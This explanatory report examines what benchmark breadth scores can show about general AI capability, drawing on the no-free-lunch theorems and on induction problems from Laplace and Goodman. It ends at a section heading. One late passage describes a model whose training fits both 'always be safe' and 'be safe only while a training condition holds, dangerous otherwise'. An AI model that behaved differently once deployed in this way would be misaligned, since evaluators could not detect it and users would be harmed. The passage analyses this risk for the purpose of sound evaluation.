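# What Scores Across Many Benchmark Tasks Can Show About General AI Capability

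## What a breadth score is and what people conclude from it

A breadth score is one number that combines an AI system's results on many different tasks. Developers quote such scores when they release a model, testing organisations use them to rank models, and many readers treat them as measures of general capability. An average over a dozen tests describes a system's performance on those tests. Whether it also describes general capability depends on how the tests relate to everything else people might ask the system to do.

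Most systems that receive these scores today are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce text and computer code. Many also run as agents, working through a job in many steps with tools such as a command line. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems for testing these systems, with a procedure for scoring the results.

### Tasks, items and weights

A task is a kind of problem together with a rule for scoring answers. An item is a single question or episode within a task. For instance, HLE-Diamond is a task with 1,000 items, all hard academic questions, and is scored by the share a model answers correctly. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 items, each a piece of scientific work that an agent must carry out at a command line, and an item counts as solved only if the result passes all its tests. The hard subset of CritPt v2 has 40 items, all research-level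 physics questions.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently of their developers, published these percentages for three language models in October 2026. It uses "evaluations" for what this report calls tasks, and often uses "tasks" for what this report calls items. The last column is the plain average.

| System | Terminal-Bench-Science | HLE-Diamond | CritPt v2, hard subset | Average |
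|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 63 | 64 | 72 | 66.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 59 | 68 | 61 | 62.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 34 | 37 | 45 | 38.7 |

Astra's physics figure comes from a run at a lower effort setting than its other two, so the comparison is not perfectly even.

The three tasks form the task pool, the set of tasks that a benchmark actually contains. The average is a breadth score. Computing it takes one more ingredient, a weight for each task, and a plain average gives every task the same weight, here one third. A statement of which tasks count and how much weight each one has is a task distribution. If a system's scores are s₁, s₂, s₃ and the weights are w₁, w₂, w₃, adding up to 1, then the breadth score is

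B = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃.

A task distribution can also include tasks that no benchmark contains. One example is all the work of a physics department, with each task weighted by the hours it takes, though nobody could run this as a test.

The ranking can depend on the weights. With 80% of the weight on HLE-Diamond and 10% on each of the others, Opus 5.5 scores 66.4 and Astra 64.7, which reverses the order of the top two. Kimi K3.1 Pro stays last under any weights because it has the lowest score in every column. Changing the pool of tasks can also reverse the top two. Artificial Analysis's full index covers nine tasks, and on it Opus 5.5 has 58 points, Astra 57 and Kimi 46.

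Someone also has to decide where one task ends and the next begins. Half of HLE-Diamond's questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. Opus 5.5 and Astra both score 78% on the reasoning half, while on the knowledge half they score 58% and 50%. Opus 5.5 leads by four points if the halves count as one task, but the models tie on one of the two tasks if the halves count separately.

### Breadth scores in use

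Three older benchmarks set the pattern for breadth scores. MMLU, from 2020, reports a model's average accuracy on multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. BIG-bench, from 2022, collected more than 200 tasks from several hundred researchers and averaged the rescaled scores. HELM, from Stanford researchers the same year, tested models on a common set of scenarios and ranked them by how often each one outscored the others. Models now score too high on tests of this sort for the results to distinguish them well. VentureBeat reported that when Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in January 2026, it removed MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, along with two other tests that companies had long cited in their marketing.

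One current example is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average over nine tasks. Knowledge work, coding, science and a "general" category of factual and academic questions each get a quarter of the weight. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks (41 in mid-2026) into one capability number per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AGI (artificial general intelligence) Score that gives ten human cognitive abilities 10% of the weight each. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

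Publishers describe their breadth scores in ambitious terms. Artificial Analysis calls its index a synthesis of "overall language model intelligence", though it adds that the index may not apply directly to every use. Epoch describes its scale as one of "general capability", and Hendrycks and colleagues treat a score of 100% as AGI. Press coverage tends to omit the caveats. After Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Artificial Analysis index with 59 points, Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) treated the ranking as a measure of "raw, generalized intelligence". The same article reported that Carbon came first on four of the nine tasks and trailed rivals at programming and knowledge work.

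### Four conclusions from one number

Someone who reads that Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59 might conclude any of four things, and each of them needs more support than the one above it:

1. The system did well on these tasks.
2. It would do well on further tasks drawn in the same way.
3. It would do well on new kinds of task.
4. It has a common ability that explains its results.

Even establishing that a system did well on certain tasks takes some care, because the answers must be marked correctly and the conditions fully reported. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, where Artificial Analysis paid ten times as much per item. The company measured 63% for GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science, whereas Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives 68.1% on the same benchmark, presumably from a run with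 a different set-up. Reports also often lack detail. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo complained in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* that many developers give a single accuracy figure per benchmark, with no breakdown of which types of question the model got right.

Forecasting a model's performance on further tasks drawn in the same way assumes there was a way of drawing them. A pollster who picks names at random from a register can estimate the views of the people on it she never rang, because chance alone decided whom she rang. Benchmark builders mostly choose tasks by judgement, and sometimes they look at the results first. For its index, Artificial Analysis left out the 30 of CritPt v2's 70 physics questions that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. Opus 5.5 scored 61% on the remaining 40. A model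 that matched that score and also solved the 30 omitted questions would score about 78% on the full set. The 61% is therefore an estimate for physics questions that pass the filter, and a physicist with a new question does not know whether it would pass.

Choosing whole tasks raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. On 3 September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Claude Fable 5.1, a model from Anthropic, five points above Astra. Version 5 of the index came out within eight weeks and puts Fable 5.1 eight points below Astra, judging by the gaps Tom's Hardware reports. The most likely reason is that the test changed. Artificial Analysis had replaced or upgraded several tasks and changed the category weights. Science, for example, went from 20% in version 4.3 to 25% now. Both versions are reasonable attempts to cover what people use language models for, but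 a reader who used the September ranking to predict the version 5 ranking would have put these two models in the wrong order.

A larger sample of tasks from the same source would not settle how a system does on new kinds of task, because the procedure that produced the pool does not cover them. A claim about untested tasks needs to specify which ones it covers and give a reason to think that success carries over to them. The Artificial Analysis index consists mostly of English text, and the company measures visual reasoning, speech and other languages separately. Success does not always carry over even to similar work. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on the index, two points above its predecessor, but lost three points on the company's separate index for coding agents because of a 14-point drop on one question-answering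 task. In other cases, success does carry over. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a simulated test of controlling a two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1, and the improvement in robot control extended to tasks for which the model had no explicit training.

David Rein, a computer scientist at the evaluation organisation METR, told Science News in early 2025 that the benchmark results companies report reveal little about real-world capabilities, although they are reasonably good for comparing models. The models he was discussing are long out of date, but his point does not depend on how high their scores were, so higher scores on the same sort of test do not refute it.

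The claim of a common ability differs from the other three because it offers an explanation. Suppose a firm hid nine specialist programs behind one interface, each good at one task in the index, with a switch that sends every item to the right specialist. The bundle could earn a very high breadth score without any single ability producing it. With several hundred specialists, it might even do well on many kinds of task that were new to its testers. Wide success therefore does not establish a common ability. Evidence for one has to come from elsewhere, chiefly from how scores on different tasks rise and fall together across many systems. A single published number cannot supply that evidence, however sophisticated the statistics behind it. The formula that Epoch AI fits gives each model exactly one capability value, so it would return one value whether or not one is enough.

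### A theorem and a pattern that seem to conflict

The no-free-lunch theorems matter for any conclusion that goes beyond the recorded scores. They prove that all learning or search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight. If one method does better than another on some problems, it does worse on others by the same total amount. A language model is the product of a learning method, so the theorems seem to rule out a system that is better in general.

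Published scores suggest otherwise. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4 on seven of the ten abilities in the AGI Score and equalled it on the other three, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores below the other two models on all three tasks in the table above. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks that model first of 74 on the index, with 65 points. GPT-6.2 Astra comes second to it on the index, and also in physics reasoning, in factual knowledge and on HLE-Diamond.

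Among models close to the top, the lead changes from task to task. Kimi has the highest score in the October results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of difficult command-line jobs, and GPT-6.2 Astra beats Fable 5.2 on Terminal-Bench-Science. Between models further apart, such as GPT-4 and GPT-5, the newer one matches or beats the older one on almost every task tested. If the theorem holds, GPT-5's gains ought to come with equally large losses on other problems, but the benchmarks show hardly any.

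## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

In the no-free-lunch theorems, a problem is a function that assigns one output to each input on a finite list, and "every possible problem" means every possible way of assigning those outputs. When the list is long, nearly all of these functions follow no pattern, so the losses that balance a method's gains can be on problems that nobody would put in a benchmark. The proofs rely heavily on giving every function equal weight.

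### Counting the functions that fit the data

Supervised learning is learning from examples whose answers are known. If three inputs, A, B and C, each have a label of 0 or 1, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible functions from inputs to labels. A learner receives the labels of A and B and must predict the label of C. In the table, 001 stands for the function that gives A and B the label 0 and C the label 1.

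| Labels the learner receives | Functions that fit them |
|---|---|
| A = 0, B = 0 | 000 and 001 |
| A = 0, B = 1 | 010 and 011 |
| A = 1, B = 0 | 100 and 101 |
| A = 1, B = 1 | 110 and 111 |

The two functions in each row agree on A and B, so both fit the learner's data, but they disagree on C. Any prediction is therefore right for one and wrong for the other, and every learner is right for four of the eight functions. There are sixteen possible learners, because a learner predicts either 0 or 1 in each of the four rows. The one that always predicts that C will match B does as well as the one that always predicts that C will differ from B. Tossing a coin is also right half the time on average.

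The same count works for any finite list. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give it for n inputs, k possible labels and m known labels. There are k^(n−m) functions that fit the data, because each of the other n − m inputs can still have any label. For any new input and any label, k^(n−m−1) of these functions give that input that label. Any prediction is therefore right for 1/k of the functions, the same share as guessing.

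Their worked example has 19 inputs and 19 possible values, both numbered from 0 to 18. The data are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and the task is to predict f(0). Most people would guess 0, assuming that f(x) = x. However, 19^16 functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the data, and each possible value of f(0) occurs in 19^15 of them. One of them takes the remainder when x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) is divided by 19, which gives f(0) = 9.

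If a statistician starts with equal probability on every function, data never improve the forecast for a new input. The data rule out the functions that do not fit but leave the rest equally probable, so each of the k labels still has probability 1/k. To do better than chance, a learner must favor some of the functions that fit its data over others. The assumptions behind that preference are called its inductive bias, and whether they help depends on which function is the true one.

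Experience with earlier problems does not supply the missing information either. Ebtekar and colleagues treat a whole function as a single label, so each problem has one function as its answer. The same count then applies to functions as it did to labels. After any number of solved problems, every possible function is the answer to the next problem in equally many of the remaining cases. The theorem therefore also bears on inferences from tested tasks to untested ones.

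All prediction methods have the same distribution of errors across the possible cases, as well as the same average. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example in which someone predicts on each of three mornings whether the porridge will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the mornings before. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three and three mistakes in one.

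The theorem requires errors to be counted only on inputs outside the training data, since a learner could otherwise gain by memorising the answers it received. Each answer must also be scored as either right or wrong. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that the theorem can fail under other ways of measuring error.

### The search theorem

David Wolpert and William Macready published the corresponding theorem for search in 1997. A search method looks for a good candidate among many, such as a cheap delivery route. A function gives each candidate a value, and the method uses all the values it has seen so far to choose which candidate to evaluate next. Igel and Toussaint restate the theorem in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. For any two search methods, any number of steps and any measure of performance, both methods reach each exact level of performance on the same number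 of functions.

The theorem has four conditions:

- The set of candidates and the set of values are both finite.
- A method never evaluates the same candidate twice.
- The performance measure depends only on the sequence of values the method has obtained, so computing time does not count.
- Every function from candidates to values has equal weight.

Counting proves this theorem too. With |X| candidates and |Y| possible values, a method without random choices produces any given sequence of m values on exactly |Y|^(|X|−m) functions. The method's first candidate is fixed, so the first value in the sequence fixes the function there. That value determines the second candidate, where the second value fixes the function, and so on. The whole sequence fixes the function at m different candidates and leaves it free at the other |X| − m. Because the count is the same for every method, all methods produce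 each sequence equally often, and no measure computed from the sequences can distinguish them. If a method makes random choices, the count holds for each possible outcome of those choices.

The ban on repeats is a real restriction, because many practical methods, including standard evolutionary algorithms, can return to a candidate they have already evaluated. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that revisiting breaks a condition on which the theorem depends. Igel and Toussaint point out that a method can avoid repeats by recording the candidates it has tried.

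Under the theorem's conditions, if n of the |X| candidates are good enough, every search method needs (|X| + 1)/(n + 1) evaluations on average to find one of them. With 99 candidates, that is 50 evaluations if one candidate is good enough and 10 if nine are.

### Performance as a match between method and problems

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, does not recommend equal weights as a description of the world. He uses them as a tool, and starts from a formula that holds for any weights. If P(f) is the probability of meeting the function f, then

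average performance = Σ P(f) × (performance on f),

where the sum runs over all functions. Wolpert derives the formula for the probability of each performance level, and this version for averages follows from it. Mathematicians call such a sum of products an inner product. One list of numbers, P(f), describes the world and contains nothing about the method. The other describes the method and contains nothing about the world. The sum is large when the method does well on the functions that have high probability.

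The eight functions on A, B and C show how this works. A learner named Repeat predicts that C has the same label as B, and one named Switch predicts the opposite. The last three columns show three possible distributions.

| Function | Learner that is right | Equal weights | Weights favouring repeats | Weights favouring switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Repeat | 0.125 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 001 | Switch | 0.125 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
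| 010 | Switch | 0.125 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 011 | Repeat | 0.125 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 100 | Repeat | 0.125 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 101 | Switch | 0.125 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 110 | Switch | 0.125 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 111 | Repeat | 0.125 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| **Accuracy of Repeat** | | **0.5** | **0.8** | **0.2** |
| **Accuracy of Switch** | | **0.5** | **0.2** | **0.8** |

Neither learner changes from one column to the next. Only the weights do, and they move Repeat's accuracy from 20% to 80%.

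For supervised learning, Wolpert proves a similar formula that uses probabilities updated on the learner's data. It requires a symmetric measure of error, in which mistaking 0 for 1 counts the same as mistaking 1 for 0. He also applies the search formula to the problem of finding the shortest tour through a set of cities, on which researchers have spent thousands of person-years. Their methods presumably work well because they match the city maps that interest those researchers, even though nobody has written down the distribution of such maps.

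### Cross-validation against anti-cross-validation

Wolpert's best-known example compares cross-validation, which almost every user of machine learning trusts, with anti-cross-validation. In cross-validation, a scientist with several candidate learning methods sets aside part of the data, trains each candidate on the rest, and counts its errors on the part set aside. She repeats this with different parts and picks the candidate with the fewest errors. Anti-cross-validation follows the same steps but picks the candidate with the most errors.

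Once the list of candidates is fixed, each scientist's procedure turns data into predictions, so it is a learner in the theorem's sense. The two procedures therefore perform equally well when averaged over all functions with equal weight.

An example with four inputs helps explain this. There are sixteen ways to label four inputs with 0 or 1. Suppose a learner is given the labels of three inputs drawn at random and must predict the fourth, and the only candidates are "always 0" and "always 1". Neither candidate needs training, so cross-validation picks the more common of the three known labels, and anti-cross-validation picks the other.

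| Labels of the four inputs | Number of functions | Accuracy of cross-validation | Accuracy of anti-cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Three the same, one different | 8 | 75% | 25% |
| Two of each | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| Average over all 16 functions | | 50% | 50% |

When a function has two labels of each kind, the three known labels always contain two of one and one of the other, so the missing label is always the rarer of the two among the known labels. Cross-validation wins on ten functions and anti-cross-validation on six, but their total winning margins are equal. Cross-validation wins on two functions by 1 and on eight by ½, for a total of 6, while anti-cross-validation wins on all six of its functions by 1.

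Wolpert does not expect anyone to switch procedures. He regards cross-validation as a formal version of the scientific method, in which scientists choose between theories by how well they predict new experiments. But he claims that preferring cross-validation requires an assumption about how the distribution of problems relates to the candidates, and that nobody has managed to state this assumption formally.

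Tom Sterkenburg, a philosopher, and Peter Grünwald, a statistician, think this concedes too much. In their view, cross-validation takes two inputs, the data and a list of candidates, and should be judged by how well it uses whatever list it receives. For a simplified version that splits the data once, the expected error is provably at most that of the best candidate plus √(ln m / n), where m is the number of candidates and n the number of examples. With 10 candidates and 10,000 examples, the extra term is about 1.5 percentage points. The guarantee holds for any data source that supplies the examples independently. Under the same conditions, the error of anti-cross-validation approaches that of the worst candidate.

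This guarantee and the equality can both be true because anti-cross-validation's wins are small but fall on a great many functions, while cross-validation's largest wins fall on very few. A larger version of the four-input case shows this. It has the same two candidates but 1,000 inputs, of which 500 drawn at random are training data. If all labels are the same, cross-validation wins by 100% to 0%. Anti-cross-validation does best when there are 500 labels of each kind, because a slight surplus of 1s in the training data then leaves a slight shortage among the rest. Its advantage there is only about 2.5 percentage points, and on those functions neither candidate is better than a coin toss.

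Sterkenburg and Grünwald prove a general result of this kind for learners that pick the rule with the fewest training errors. Given enough data for the number of rules, picking the rule with the most training errors can work better only if every rule on the list is close to useless, in which case the best and worst rules perform nearly the same.

Wolpert answers that guarantees of this type hold the function fixed and average over the data sets it might produce, whereas a scientist has one data set and does not know the function. Turning such a guarantee into a preference between learners on new inputs requires an assumption about P(f). He does allow that cross-validation might one day be justified by head-to-head comparisons in which one method sometimes wins by a margin that the other never achieves.

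The two sides agree on the mathematics. Sterkenburg and Grünwald have the stronger argument for someone who has reason to believe that at least one candidate is good, because that person can use the guarantee to choose a procedure. The guarantee doesn't help with choosing the candidates, which requires an assumption about the problems.

### Sets that are closed under permutation

Nobody faces every possible function, and the search theorem's conclusion often no longer holds when some functions are excluded. But all search methods still perform equally on some smaller sets. A set of functions is closed under permutation if reordering the inputs of any function in the set always gives a function that is also in the set. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley sharpened the theorem in 2001 by proving that all non-repeating search methods perform equally on a uniformly weighted set exactly when the set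 is closed under permutation.

For example, a function that assigns 0 or 1 to each of four inputs can be written as its four values in order. The set {1000, 0100, 0010, 0001} is closed, since relabelling the inputs can only move the 1. On this set, any method that looks for the 1 needs 2.5 evaluations on average. The smaller set {1000, 0100} is not closed. On it, a method that starts with the first two inputs needs 1.5 evaluations on average, while one that works backwards from the fourth needs 3.5.

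Closure is enough for equality because it leaves no pattern for a search method to exploit. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) explains that even if a search method were given the number of remaining candidates with each value, every arrangement of those values would still be equally likely. Searching is then like turning over the cards of a shuffled pack, where no order is better than another.

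Closed sets are rare. Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, count them by sorting functions into groups that have the same values in different arrangements. With four inputs and two values, there is one group for each possible number of 1s:

| Number of 1s | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions in the group | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

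A closed set that contains one function from a group must contain the whole group, because relabelling can turn any member of the group into any other. The closed sets are therefore the possible combinations of the five groups, and 2^5 − 1 = 31 of these are non-empty. The sixteen functions form 2^16 − 1 = 65,535 non-empty sets, so about one in 2,100 is closed. With eight inputs, only 511 of roughly 10^77 non-empty sets are closed.

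These figures describe a set chosen at random, but real problems aren't chosen that way, so the closed sets might be the ones that matter. Igel and Toussaint therefore add an argument about structure. In most practical search problems, some candidates are neighbours, such as two delivery routes that differ in one stop, and neighbours have fairly similar values. Suppose four candidates stand in a row, their values are 0, 1 or 2, and neighbours never differ by more than 1. The function 0122 meets this limit, but relabelling the candidates can turn it into 0212, which jumps from 0 to 2 and so falls outside the set. Any set with such a limit on steepness is not closed if the limit is below the largest difference in value that occurs in the set. A limit on the number of local minima (candidates with lower values than all their neighbours) has the same effect if it is below the largest possible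 number.

### Unequal weights

The sharpened theorem gives equal weight to every function in the set. Igel and Toussaint extended it to arbitrary weights. They showed that all non-repeating search methods perform equally on every performance measure exactly when functions in the same group have the same probability. Functions in different groups can have different probabilities. For example, with four inputs, if 0000 and 1111 each have probability one half, all these methods still perform equally because they obtain the same values on a constant function.

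One direction of the proof follows from the sharpened theorem. Each group is closed and has equal weights within it, so all methods tie on each group, and they still tie when the groups are added up.

For the other direction, suppose 1000 has probability p and 0100 has a different probability q. One method always evaluates the inputs in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and another in the order 2, 1, 3, 4. The performance measure is 1 if the full sequence of values is 1, 0, 0, 0, and 0 otherwise. The first method scores 1 only on 1000 and the second only on 0100, so their average scores are p and q, which differ. The same construction works for any two functions in a group.

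Very few distributions meet the condition. Because the sixteen probabilities must add up to 1, only fifteen of them can be chosen freely, and the condition reduces this to four. A distribution picked at random meets it with probability zero. Igel and Toussaint conclude that one cannot expect the equality to hold in realistic cases.

Wolpert insists that showing the real distribution to be non-uniform establishes nothing about which search method to use. This is compatible with Igel and Toussaint's result, which is about whether methods differ at all, not which method the difference favours. In the table of weights above, both non-uniform columns separate Repeat from Switch, but in opposite directions, so someone who knows only that the weights are unequal has no reason to prefer either learner.

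The difference may also be too small or too odd to matter. Moving a millionth of the probability from one function to another in the same group breaks the equality. In the proof, the methods differ on a measure that rewards one exact sequence of values, which no practitioner would care about. Preferring one method therefore requires stating which functions have more weight and giving a reason to think the method does well on them.

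Closure under permutation, the condition for search methods to tie, does not guarantee that learners tie. For example, if the only possible functions are 000 and 111, with equal weight, all search methods tie, but Repeat is always right about C and Switch is always wrong. For all sixteen learners to tie, the two functions in each row of the first table must have equal weight. If the known labels could belong to any two of the three inputs, all eight functions must have equal weight, because changing one label at a time can turn any function into any other.

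Wolpert also argues for equality without assuming that P(f) is uniform. Because P(f) could favor any functions, he averages over all possible distributions, giving each equal weight. By symmetry, every function then has the same average probability, so all search methods again perform equally well on average. A method that does better than average under some distributions must do correspondingly worse under others.

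Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this only moves the difficulty up a level, since weighting distributions equally needs as much defence as weighting functions equally. They also cite a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, in which the uniform distribution amounts to a universe where learning is impossible, so it is unsurprising that all learners tie. Sterkenburg and Grünwald put the burden of proof on whoever assumes the uniform distribution.

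Their objection refutes the claim that all methods really are equivalent, but it does not show which distribution of problems to use instead. Any proposed distribution needs its own defence, including the universal distribution, which favours problems that short computer programs can generate.

### Every learner fails somewhere

Another form of the theorem requires no weights. For every learner, there is some task on which it fails while another learner succeeds. The philosopher Gordon Belot, in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020), calls such results absolute, in contrast to results that depend on how performance is averaged across tasks.

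The example with A, B and C proves a small version of the theorem. If a learner predicts 0 for C after receiving 0 for both A and B, it fails on the function 001, while a learner that always predicts 1 succeeds. If the first learner predicts 1 for C instead, it fails on 000, while a learner that always predicts 0 succeeds.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe a version of the no-free-lunch theorem for larger problems, from a textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David. When the training data cover at most half of the inputs, every learner has some task on which its expected error is at least one quarter, although another learner makes no errors there. Sterkenburg and Grünwald prefer this version to the averaged one. They take it to show that there is no universal "data-only" learner, meaning one that works from data alone and does well on every task where some other such learner does.

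Belot studies learners that receive an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and predict each next digit. On one definition, a learner succeeds on a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes. Every learner then succeeds on a countable set of sequences, meaning they could all appear in a numbered list, and fails on an uncountable set, which is too large for any such list. This is because, after a learner's last mistake on a sequence, its predictions match every remaining digit, so the digits up to that point determine the whole sequence. There are only countably many finite beginnings, so the learner can succeed on only countably many sequences.

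The absolute form allows one learner to be better than another, in the sense that it succeeds wherever the other does and on at least one more sequence. For any learner and any sequence on which it fails, a second learner can predict the digits of that sequence for as long as the data match it, and copy the first learner after any mismatch. The second learner succeeds on that sequence and wherever the first one did, because any other sequence eventually differs from it. Belot calls results of this type "better-but-no-best", since the same step then produces a third learner that is better than the second. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used the idea in the 1960s to argue that there can be no cleverest learning machine.

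The averaged theorem rules this out, because any gain on some tasks is matched by an equal loss on others. Neither form shows how often the tasks that a given learner fails would come up in practice.

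## Reasoning from tested tasks to untested ones

In a benchmark, both the AI system and the evaluator have to generalize from known cases to unknown ones. The system has to solve a new task using the instructions, any examples and what it learned in training. The evaluator has to predict how the system will do on some tasks from how it did on others. The no-free-lunch theorems are therefore relevant to both.

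The system's inputs are items and its labels are correct answers, while the evaluator's inputs are whole tasks and the labels are "pass" and "fail". A model can be very good at finding answers even if its results on past tasks don't establish whether it will pass untested ones.

Wolpert gives an example about evaluation. Professors Smith and Jones each design a search method for every problem they are given, and an observer records whose method did better. Smith has won most of the time so far. One forecaster predicts that Smith will keep winning, and another predicts that Jones will win from now on. If every possible record of wins has equal weight, the two forecasters do equally well on future problems, even if Jones always searches at random. A leaderboard comparing two language models is the same kind of record. Wolpert adds that contests with hidden test data, a very common way to compare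 learning methods, also depend on an unstated assumption about which problems the world contains.

### What a trained model brings to a new task

A system can outperform others on the tasks people care about if its inductive bias suits those tasks. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, concludes that the no-free-lunch theorems don't rule out general AI, because it only has to work in our universe, not in every possible one.

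Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, offer evidence that real data and real models both lean toward simplicity. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the data. Among all strings of 0s and 1s of a given length, at most one in 524,288 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself. If all possible data were equally likely, a dataset would therefore almost certainly be close to incompressible.

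Real data usually have patterns that random labels lack. Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks, the type of program behind language models, to predict the labels in collections of photographs and in tables of figures. They then used each network's predictions to compress the labels. For most of the tables, the compressed labels and the compressed network together took fewer bits than the original labels, which would almost never happen with random labels.

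The networks also favour simple patterns. Goldblum and colleagues tested GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on number sequences. It gave far higher probability to sequences generated by short formulas than to more complex ones, and this tendency was stronger in larger versions. Untrained language models with random settings showed it too. The researchers also converted data tables, on subjects such as flight delays, into images with one pixel per column, and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still fitted the correct labels more readily than random ones.

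Training adds much more to this built-in bias. Ebtekar and colleagues treat a model's training data, or the parameters that store it, as background information the model has when it starts a new problem. So a trained model starts with assumptions, and treating every function as equally likely poorly describes the problems it meets.

Ebtekar and colleagues accept much of this but point out that a pattern's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. They also object that any argument from past success faces the no-free-lunch problem again at a higher level. They add that evolution has the same limit, since natural selection prepares creatures for new inputs only if the first population was already biased towards suitable functions.

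Even an excellent inductive bias doesn't solve the evaluator's problem. Ebtekar and colleagues mention image classifiers that distinguish water birds from land birds by the water in the background. Suppose an evaluator tests such a classifier on eight sets of photographs, all with ducks on ponds and sparrows in trees. It passes all eight, but so would a classifier that recognises the birds themselves. The two would differ on a set with ducks on dry land, which she hasn't tried. Knowing how the classifier works could help her predict the result, but she can't learn that from the eight passes.

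### Eight passes out of eight

Suppose an evaluator cares about ten pass-or-fail tasks. She has tested a system on eight of them, and it passed them all. What should she expect on the other two?

Ten tasks have 2^10 = 1,024 possible patterns of passes and failures. Suppose we treat them all as equally likely. If a system passes the first eight tasks, four patterns remain: it passes both remaining tasks, only the ninth, only the tenth, or neither. Its expected score on the last two tasks is therefore 50%. It would also be 50% if the system had failed the first eight, because the same four possibilities would remain for the last two.

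She might instead assume that the tasks share one unknown success rate. The system then passes each task with the same probability, independently of the others, and before testing she considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* gives the resulting formula, which Pierre-Simon Laplace published in 1814 as the rule of succession:

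probability of passing the next task = (passes + 1) / (tasks tested + 2).

If a system has passed all eight tested tasks, the probability that it passes the next one is 9/10, and the probability that it passes both remaining tasks is 9/10 × 10/11, or about 82%. If it has failed all eight, the probability that it passes the next one is 1/10.

Both assumptions spread probability evenly, one over patterns of passes and failures and the other over success rates. Before any testing, the probability of ten passes in ten tasks is 1 in 1,024 under the first assumption and 1 in 11 under the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long-standing objection to the idea that ignorance justifies equal probabilities, which is that the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities.

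A formula from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap connects the two answers. For eight passes out of eight, it gives (8 + k) / (8 + 2k), where k is a positive number the evaluator must choose. A large k means she strongly expected a success rate near one half.

| Value of k | Probability of passing the next task |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% |
| 1 (Laplace's rule) | 90% |
| 8 | 67% |
| 100 | 52% |

As k grows, the probability approaches 50%, which is what it would be if all patterns were equally likely. The eight results are the same in every row, so she cannot work out k from them without a further assumption.

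The shared success rate also implies that the tasks are exchangeable, meaning that swapping the results of any two tasks doesn't change the probability of the pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes exchangeability as a natural way to formalise David Hume's assumption that the past resembles the future. Exchangeability alone doesn't let the evaluator learn about untested tasks from tested ones, since tasks are also exchangeable when every pattern of results is equally likely. She learns from the eight passes only because she is also unsure of the shared success rate. Exchangeability is hard to defend if, for example, the eight tested tasks are written exams and the other two involve controlling a robot.

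The passes themselves are evidence about which assumption is right. Eight straight passes have probability 1/9 under the assumption of a shared success rate and 1/256 under the assumption that all patterns are equally likely. An evaluator who began with equal confidence in the two assumptions would now be 97% confident in the shared rate and would estimate the probability of passing the next task at about 89%.

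This works only because she left other hypotheses out. One of them is that the system passes exactly the eight tested tasks and fails the other two. If that were true, the results she saw would have a probability of 1, so they support this hypothesis more strongly than they support a shared rate. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty with the word "grue", which applies to green things observed before a certain date and to blue things not observed before then. Every emerald observed before that date is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" predict different colours for emeralds first observed later.

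Ebtekar and colleagues give a version of this problem for AI safety. Suppose some condition holds throughout a model's training but not once people start using it. Training on safe answers then fits two rules equally well: "always be safe" and "be safe while the condition holds, and dangerous otherwise". An evaluator may be reasonable to dismiss the second kind of rule, but she has to justify this from what she knows about the tasks and the system. Sometimes that knowledge supports the second kind of rule, as when a developer has prepared its system specifically for the eight tested tasks.

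### Drawing the eight tasks at random

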